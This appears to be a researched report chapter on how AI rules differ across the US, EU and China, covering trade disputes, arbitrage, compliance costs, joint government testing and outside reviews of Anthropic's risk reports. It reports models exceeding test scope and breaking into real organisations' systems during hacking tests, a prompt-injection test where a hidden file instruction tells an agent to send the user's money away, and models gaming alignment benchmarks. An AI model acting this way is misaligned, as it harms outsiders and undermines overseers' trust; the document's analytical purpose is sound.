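The main American complaints about EU digital rules concern competition and online content. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The US Trade Representative's office then threatened "fees or restrictions" on European services, according to TechInformed's *U.S. Threatens Fees or Restrictions on European Service Providers*. It could impose them under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows retaliation against foreign practices that the US government finds unfair. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that the office named several European companies that had enjoyed free access to the American market, including the French model developer Mistral AI. An AI company could thus face fees or restrictions because of a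 dispute that has little to do with AI safety.

In April 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that Washington was discussing the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, with the Commission "really for the first time ever". In July a group of lawmakers asked for a Section 301 case against the two digital laws (The Next Web, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On 24 July the president announced an investigation over billions of dollars in fines on American technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301 to Counter the EU* (2026) welcomed the investigation and also focused on the Digital Markets Act.

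The AI Act is a minor part of this dispute. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) asked USTR to treat it as a trade barrier. ICLE estimates that the Act and several other EU measures each cost, or will probably cost, major American technology firms more than $100 million a year in direct compliance. ICLE was arguing for action against these laws, and its figure for the Act is partly a forecast because the main duties for high-risk systems have not begun. The campaign group Public Citizen also listed AI laws such as the EU's among the digital policies at issue. But the Section 301 findings that USTR (2026) announced on 25 November concerned excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, not digital or AI rules.

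Trade pressure can also encourage recognition. The 2025 framework promised mutual recognition for cars, and the EU might later offer something similar for AI rules in return for lower tariffs. By spring 2026 the framework was still not a signed agreement, although the United States had signed reciprocal trade deals with nine other economies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* (2026).

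A harder problem is that the EU would have no binding American standards to recognise. American car makers follow binding federal safety standards that a European regulator can read and judge, but the United States has no comparable federal law on AI safety. NIST's framework is voluntary, and the government keeps its framework on early access to models secret. The SEC, by contrast, could read the international accounting standards it was about to accept in 2007.

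### Washington against the states

The binding American rules on advanced models are state laws, California's and, from January 2027, New York's, and the federal government has been trying to weaken state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 (summarised in Fattahi 2026, *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*), which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of them within 90 days. Colorado's rules on discrimination were a particular target. The order cannot override a state law by itself; a court has to strike the law down, or Congress has to replace it.

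This makes recognition difficult for a foreign government. If the EU wanted to accept California's incident reports, it would normally negotiate with the federal government, which does not enforce SB 53 and might prefer it gone. The Constitution restricts agreements between states and foreign powers, so California could not easily sign one alone. California could change its own law to accept EU reports, just as SB 53 already allows for federal ones, but the EU would have to accept California's reports without a treaty. The SEC and the European Commission accepted each other's accounting rules without one in 2007 and 2008, when each expected the other's to last.

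Fattahi expected the gap between the EU and the United States to widen from August 2026, when the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin. The EU postponed those duties. For now, European and American rules on hiring software differ less in practice than on paper, but only because the stricter ones are not yet in force.

### China's separate system

China takes part in SC 42's work and also runs a full national system of its own. In 2024 it adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, GB/T 45081, without changing its content. Chinese and international requirements for how a company organises its work on AI therefore match.

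China has its own rules on what a model may say. It requires companies to register systems that can influence public opinion and to submit them to security assessments (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026, *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*). A compulsory national standard, GB 45438, has governed the labelling of AI-generated content since September 2025. Another standard, GB/T 45654, has set out security requirements for generative AI services since November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has good reason to follow it.

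GB/T 45654 grew out of a document that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued in February 2024. The document lists 31 risks and requires a company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework have no such numerical pass mark.

A foreign regulator could still learn little from a pass, because the 90% applies to all the answers together. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions concern discrimination. A model that fails 80 of those and none of the others scores 92% and passes, but a European regulator would care about the 80 failures. The first group of risks also covers political content, such as threats to state power, and a European regulator would not want to count a refusal to criticise the Chinese government as a success. The two sides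 could share the method of sampling questions and scoring answers, but to recognise each other's results they would have to agree on which answers are safe.

### Have AI companies exploited the differences?

In arbitrage, a company keeps doing business but does it under a laxer rule. Holding a product back from Europe is not enough on its own, though people often describe any such decision as a reaction to strict AI rules, and sometimes as arbitrage. A company that stays out of a market avoids its rules but also gives up the revenue, and one that enters late usually has to comply then.

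Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023 after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had received too little information. Google launched Bard there in July with more explanation and more controls for users. The delay did not get Google a laxer rule, and the regulator's questions seem to have improved the product slightly. The relevant law was the EU's data protection regulation, since the AI Act had not yet passed.

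Apple also delayed its AI features in the EU. In June 2024 it said it would withhold the features, called Apple Intelligence, from EU customers that year because the Digital Markets Act might force it to open its devices to rivals in unsafe ways. They reached European iPhones in spring 2025, with the law still in force. The evidence about Apple's motive is mixed. It had a reason to blame a law it was fighting, and the same software update added several European languages, so translation may account for some of the delay.

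Meta came closer to arbitrage. In July 2024 it said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Under the terms for Llama 3.2, released that September, people who live in the EU and companies based there have no rights to the multimodal models, but they may use finished products built with them. A Parisian start-up therefore may not use the models to build an app that describes photographs, but an American company may build one and sell it in Paris.

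Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, the second company takes on the model provider's duties. A licence could therefore move the AI Act's obligations from a large developer to a small customer. It is doubtful whether Meta's terms count as a clear exclusion, given the exception for users. They also predate the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, and Meta's quarrel at the time was largely about using Europeans' posts as training data. The public licence is strong evidence of what Meta did, but there is much less evidence that the AI Act was the reason or that Meta saved anything.

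Tencent's licence for its video model HunyuanVideo excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The United Kingdom has no general AI law, so AI rules, the usual explanation for such exclusions, may not be the only reason. Copyright or data protection may have worried Tencent as much.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies still had to comply with the Act, but they gave up a convenient way to show compliance and kept more freedom over how to do it. They would face a laxer rule only if the Commission let them do less than the companies that signed.

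Moving to another country is the form of arbitrage with the least evidence. Fattahi forecasts that some AI development will relocate to places with lighter regulation, but names no developer that has done so. Moving would also achieve little on its own, because the AI Act applies to anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever they are based. Repo 105 worked because Lehman could rely on an English legal opinion in its American accounts. Under the AI Act, a developer cannot similarly use a lenient country's approval to enter the EU market. This lack of recognition makes honest companies duplicate work, but it also prevents the most obvious form of arbitrage. A recognition agreement would have to keep preventing it, for example by accepting foreign test results but not foreign limits on risk.

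### One standard-setter or one format?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a way around country-by-country recognition. An International AI Organization would certify governments instead of companies, as international bodies already check how countries oversee aviation. Member states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. The ban would give governments a reason to follow the standards, since those that ignored them would lose markets, but it is also the part of the plan least likely to win political support. The United States is investigating the EU over fines on a handful of companies, and is unlikely to accept a body that could block American products.

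A body modelled on the IASB would need no bans, because each jurisdiction would decide whether to adopt its standards. IFRS spread this way after the EU made it compulsory, so an AI board would probably need one large economy to commit early. The EU is the obvious candidate, but it asked for its own standards for the AI Act. AI standards would also be harder to set. When the IASB decides how a company should record goodwill, it can examine decades of accounts prepared under each method, but nobody has comparable evidence on which test results predict that a model will cause harm.

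In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely home. American officials who want the United States to lead on AI standards have an obvious reason not to join.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp gave the best reply to all such plans in 2020, when they asked whether governments should centralise AI governance. They accepted that a single body could save effort and stop companies from choosing the most convenient forum. But it might also be slow to set up and change, and governments that locked in a bad design could end up worse off than with several competing bodies. The history of accounting supports the concern about slowness. The IASC took six years to remove options from its standards, and accounting changed far more slowly than AI does.

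Others would leave the laws alone and standardise the information supplied with a system. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as deliberate overlap between rules, partly to stop companies from seeking out a lenient regulator. Its proposals for standard-setters include producing standards faster and using certification to unify different regimes. One lesson it draws from other industries, including nanotechnology and the internet, is to agree early on definitions and measurements. The EU–US council also began this way, and its failure suggests that agreement on terms needs some further incentive.

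Wasi and colleagues propose that each AI system come with a machine-readable file, like the label on a food packet. The file would report measures of bias and energy use and describe where the training data came from. Each country would apply its own limits to the same file. Wasi and colleagues expect large buyers to spread the format by demanding it, as the US government did with lists of the components in software it buys. This route is realistic because it needs no treaty, and it would give outsiders figures instead of only a certificate.

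Developers would have to report one overall measure of fairness and one for subgroups, but the format would still let them choose which measures to use. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are qualified for a job, and hiring software selects exactly those 90 people. It makes no errors for either sex, so it scores perfectly on a measure that compares error rates. On a measure that compares selection rates, the software selects women at half the rate of men (30% against 60%), well below the four-fifths ratio that American regulators use as a warning sign. Two developers with identical software could therefore publish very different labels.

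Wasi and colleagues would require developers to document the measure they chose, which helps a careful reader. They also concede that established companies can capture a technical standard and turn it into a trade barrier, so they want open rules and cheap tools for small firms. Their three subjects leave out the dangers that worry frontier developers most, such as help with biological weapons. A label could score that risk only after developers and governments had agreed on a test, and publishing its details could help the people the test is meant to stop.

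## What differing standards cost safety testing and assurance, 2023–2026

Because governments do not recognise each other's AI rules, a developer that sells in several countries has to prove similar things more than once. Companies complain most about this duplicated work, but differing standards can also burden anyone who has to judge whether a system is safe.

| Cost | Example | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
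| Duplicated work | A developer writes two reports on one incident for two authorities | The developer, and its customers if it raises prices |
| Results that cannot be compared | Two laboratories publish different success rates for the same model | Anyone who has to choose a model or set a limit |
| Gaps that no standard covers | Each laboratory decides for itself how to contain a hacking test | The people whose computers the model attacks |
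| Certificates that people over-read | A hospital takes a certificate for good management as proof that a chatbot is safe | The hospital and its patients |

Differences between standards directly cause duplicated work and incomparable results. A single world standard could still leave gaps, and people could misread its certificates. Having many standards probably makes both problems worse, because people can more easily assume that some other document covers the subject.

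### What companies pay

Faveri and colleagues point to a collection of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, and report that companies are unsure which ones to follow and which outside firms to hire to check their compliance. Google's charitable arm paid for the research, and Google would gain from simpler rules. The confusion is still easy to believe, but its cost is harder to estimate.

The best-known estimates date from 2021 and concern the EU's AI Act, which was then a proposal. The European Commission put the cost of compliance at €6,000–7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for checking it. The Commission was promoting the law and had a reason to prefer low figures. A study it had ordered from two consultancies and the Brussels think tank CEPS based its estimate on the working time each requirement would take. For a company that did none of the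 required work already, the estimate was about 17% of the cost of the system, or €29,000.

The Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of the think tank ITIF and a critic of the Act, used the study to predict a cost of €31 billion over five years. It also warned that a small or medium-sized company could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. Three CEPS researchers replied that most companies already do some of the required work and that most AI systems are not high-risk. They were defending CEPS's own study, but the objection is sound, because requiring tests that a company already runs does not add to its costs.

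None of these figures measures the cost of differing rules. Suppose a developer of hiring software would spend €100,000 to meet the EU's rules or €80,000 to meet another country's rules alone. It can reuse much of the work, so meeting both would cost €130,000. If the two countries shared one set of equally protective rules that cost €100,000 to meet, the developer would save €30,000, which is the cost of the difference. The remaining €100,000 is the cost of having rules at all. ICLE's estimate of the Act's cost to American technology firms also combines the two.

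The cost of differing standards was easier to isolate in accounting, where companies prepared reconciliations only because two sets of rules differed. The SEC estimated the reconciliation fees at about $40,000 a year per company. The nearest equivalents in AI are the separate documents that OpenAI and Anthropic keep for legal compliance, and neither company seems to have published what its documents cost.

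### Three joint tests by government institutes

The evidence is much better on how far test results depend on the tester. Government AI institutes from several countries have worked together on this since November 2024, in a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a joint exercise that followed earlier ones in November 2024 and February 2025.

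In the 2024 exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its academic knowledge, its command of several languages, and whether it added facts that were not in the supplied text. According to the US government's summary, small differences in method could affect the results. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, in which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) compared AI judges with human ones and examined whether results changed with the test language.

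The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Nine members took part, including Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In one kind of task, a user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. In another, an otherwise harmless file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, and the agent was supposed to ignore it. Two models attempted the same 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. Depending on the language, the larger model passed 33–57% of the tasks and the smaller one passed 14–35%.

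On some tasks, an agent failed if it took a harmful action, refused a harmless request or could not operate its tools. A model that was bad at using tools could therefore score as badly as one that acted harmfully. A laboratory that counted only harmful actions as failures would have published higher scores for the same behaviour.

The score also depended on whether a human or an AI judged the agent. Human annotators disagreed with one AI judge on 15–36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23–41%. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it for going that far, while an AI judge might pass it because it had not finished.

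Suppose human graders pass 72 of the 156 tasks (46%) and the AI judge disagrees with them on 39. If every disagreement favours the model, the judge passes 111 tasks (71%). In practice some disagreements cancel out, but the AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans. In Mandarin Chinese, both AI judges were stricter than the humans, so readers cannot correct the judges' pass rates by subtracting a fixed amount.

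Britain led the hacking tests. The three members that ran them were Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Models E and F normally had ten attempts at each of 79 tasks from the Intercode collection and 40 from Cybench, a harder one. The testers then changed one thing at a time.

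| What the testers changed | How far results moved |
|---|---|
| The collection of tasks | Model E solved 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench; Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2% |
| The wording of the instructions | On Intercode, E fell from 67.5% to about 62%, and F from 56.5% to between 51% and 56% |
| The temperature, which controls how random a model's output is | E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings; F changed little |
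| The amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of text) | Almost no change for E |
| Access to one of the main tools | Success fell slightly, but the models used far more text to get there |

The choice of tasks mattered most, unsurprisingly, since Cybench is meant to be hard. Depending on the tasks, a headline could describe the same model in the same week as solving most hacking tasks or few of them.

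The other settings mattered less than the institutes had expected. They found no statistically significant effect from changing the wording of the instructions or removing a tool. Making tests comparable might therefore require standardizing only the tasks and a few settings. But the institutes tested only two models, and temperature clearly affected one and not the other.

Faults in the tests also lowered the scores. One task told the agent to open encrypt.txt when the file was actually named encrypt.py, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A search for phrases such as "timeout" found signs of technical problems in 40% of F's failed attempts and 13% of E's. More capable models might have worked around these problems. A laboratory that fixed or excluded the faulty tasks would probably report a higher success rate for the same model.

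All these differences appeared among institutes that had agreed to use the same tasks and much of the same software. Laboratories that had not coordinated would probably differ more.

### One attempt or ten

The models often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another. Model F did so on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks (57%) and Model E on 39 (49%). For these tasks, a tester's verdict can depend on how many attempts it allows and how it counts them.

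Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 30% of single attempts, and two testers both set the danger threshold at 50%. Tester A reports the 30% rate and concludes that the model is below the threshold. Tester B gives the model ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the model succeeds at least once about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), so B concludes that it is far above the threshold. Two attempts would have been enough to cross it, since 1 − 0.7² = 51%.

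Neither tester has made a mistake. B's method suits a hacker who can see immediately whether an attack worked and try again a minute later. A's is more accurate if each failed attempt uses up rare materials or alerts the police.

A reader also cannot always convert one result into the other. If a model solves 30 out of 100 tasks every time and never solves the other 70, both testers report 30%. If it solves each of the 100 tasks in 30% of attempts, A still reports 30% but B reports about 97%. Models E and F fell between these extremes. To convert A's figure into B's, a reader needs the results for each task, not just the overall percentage.

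The leading developers word their danger thresholds differently. Even with identical wording, two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one counted as A does and the other as B does.

### What test reports leave out

Developers could remove much of this confusion by publishing how they test. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a reporting standard called STREAM, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It initially covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it explain what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. Testers A and B could both follow STREAM without changing their methods, and a reader would see why their verdicts differed. But STREAM is voluntary, and a developer may have good reason to keep the questions in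 a biological test secret.

Other researchers score how much developers disclose. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues launched the *Foundation Model Transparency Index* in 2023 with 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 37 out of 100 that year, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used some new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so its average is hard to compare with earlier ones, and the fall does not necessarily mean that developers became more secretive. In 2025, IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, which means that IBM disclosed far more about its models, but not necessarily that they were safer.

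Full disclosure also helps less if developers use the same word for different things. Some developers now write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that without standard categories, safety claims from different organisations are "incomparable", because one team's "robustness claim" may mean something different from another's. One developer might call a chatbot robust because spelling mistakes do not confuse it, and another because users cannot trick it into giving dangerous advice.

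Lee and colleagues propose common categories of claims, arguments and evidence. They also describe a problem that shared vocabulary cannot solve. Developers often argue that an AI system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, but those may never have been certified as safe. Two systems can both be no worse than what they replaced and still differ greatly in how often they cause harm.

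### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can question a developer's account, but they also need a standard to judge it against. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". No common standard specifies how much evidence a developer needs to make such a claim.

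In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

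An accounting auditor who lacks adequate evidence cannot normally give a clean opinion, even if the figures look right. METR had no comparable rule for turning its findings on Anthropic into a verdict, so a reader can take its review as a pass based on the level of risk or as a fail based on the quality of the evidence.

METR also had limited access. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its own review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

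METR had much more access for its next review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report, so comparisons between the two reports have to account for changes in both the threshold and the models.

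Outsiders could see less of the evidence this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR said much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, which makes it more important for other experts to see it.

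METR had been more critical in the spring. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had based its judgement of what the model could do mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) then published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. The exchange seems to have improved the report, but the two organisations had to work out between them what would count as adequate support.

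Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the independence rules for accounting auditors, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The objection about authority is hard to answer. The objection about independence is a weaker criticism of these reviews because METR repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, though readers shouldn't have to judge a reviewer's independence by how harsh its conclusions are.

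METR has also tried applying one measure to several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. This makes the four companies easier to compare, although the measure is still METR's own and the exercise was a pilot.

### Hacking tests that reached the internet

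Gaps in the standards are hard to count because nobody keeps a list of the subjects that no standard covers. A serious gap became visible in the summer of 2026, when several organisations disclosed that models had affected real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking abilities.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The same outside partner built all four tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. After discovering a fourth that the search had missed, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

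The News, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake by Irregular, a testing company. UK AISI, by contrast, had connected its tests to the internet on purpose, which was its normal practice at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of the institute's 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

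These figures also show why people should not compare results from different tests. Nine in 43 is almost 10,000 times the rate of three in 141,000, but the models, tasks and internet access differed, and most of the 141,000 runs may have given the model no chance to do harm.

A common standard could have required testers to check that the connection was off before each run and to get permission before leaving it on, though a testing company could still have misconfigured a system. After the incidents, OpenAI promised to work with government institutes, evaluators and other developers on shared practices for dangerous tests. In October, NIST and two American security agencies published voluntary practices that cover how to respond to incidents during testing. These have begun to close the gap, but only after models had harmed outsiders.

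### Reading too much into a certificate

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, so a hospital that treats one as proof of a chatbot's safety has misunderstood it. Buyers can easily make this mistake because they may see the words "AI" and "certified" together and not check the scope. That possibility doesn't show how many buyers make the mistake or whether it has harmed anyone. Researchers could estimate how common it is by asking buyers what they believe the certificate proves and comparing their answers with what the auditors checked.

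METR's reviews could be misread in a similar way. "METR agrees that the risk is low" is an accurate summary of the October review, but it leaves out METR's reason and its doubts about the evidence. A customer who read only that sentence could conclude that Anthropic's safeguards had passed an inspection.

Outside checks are still worth having, as the accounting studies on enforcement suggest.

### The case for variety

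Governments have good reasons not to respond to these problems by agreeing on a single testing method as soon as possible.

Nobody yet knows which testing methods work best. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. Cotra wants researchers to produce far more evidence before anyone writes safety standards. Cotra works at METR, which does this kind of research, but the joint exercise supports the argument. The institutes' first instructions for the AI judges listed only ways to fail. These did not work well, so the institutes added ways to pass. France's institute then tried another version because the judges were still spending effort on a question whose answer the testers already knew. If the first version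 had been an international standard, national bodies might have had to vote before anyone could replace it.

Different tests can also catch different failures. Suppose each of two tests misses 40% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, only 16% (0.4 × 0.4) of those models pass both. If both tests miss the same models, 40% still pass. Anthropic's four incidents all came from tests by one partner. If every developer had to use the same supplier, one mistake could affect them all. UK AISI's unusual decision to allow internet access also revealed behaviour that a sealed test might have missed, though real people bore the consequences.

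An early standard could also lock in a weak testing method. In the joint exercise, Model E gained almost nothing from a limit of 5 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A committee writing a standard in 2025 could reasonably have set the limit at 2.5 million. A later model that made steady progress over longer runs would then look less dangerous than it was, until the committee revised the standard.

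A single public test would also give every developer the same target, making it easier to game than several tests, some of them secret. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether a model does well on alignment benchmarks because it is safe or because its training taught it to game them.

These arguments are strong, but they assume that a model must face every test. If the developer can choose among tests, having more methods makes a dangerous model more likely to be cleared. Suppose there are five methods, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. A developer that tries all five and publishes only the best result has a 41% chance of clearing it (1 − 0.9⁵). Having two testers with different methods helps a regulator only if the regulator can work out why they disagree.

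Common reporting rules would avoid most of this conflict. Developers could use any method, provided they disclosed every test they ran, the number of attempts, the judge, the settings and the results for each task. Tester B could then recalculate Tester A's figure, much as analysts could undo JP Morgan's netting. Governments could add a small set of shared tests for comparison without prescribing the rest.

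Cotra expects the industry to need shared technical rules in the long run, applying to every company, including across borders. The disagreement is over what should come first, and Cotra would start with public evidence, so that rival companies can copy what works, outside scientists can take part, and readers can tell a good evaluator from one that favors the developer. Anthropic's redactions show how hard this will be, because the evidence most useful to outsiders may also be what a developer least wants its rivals to see.
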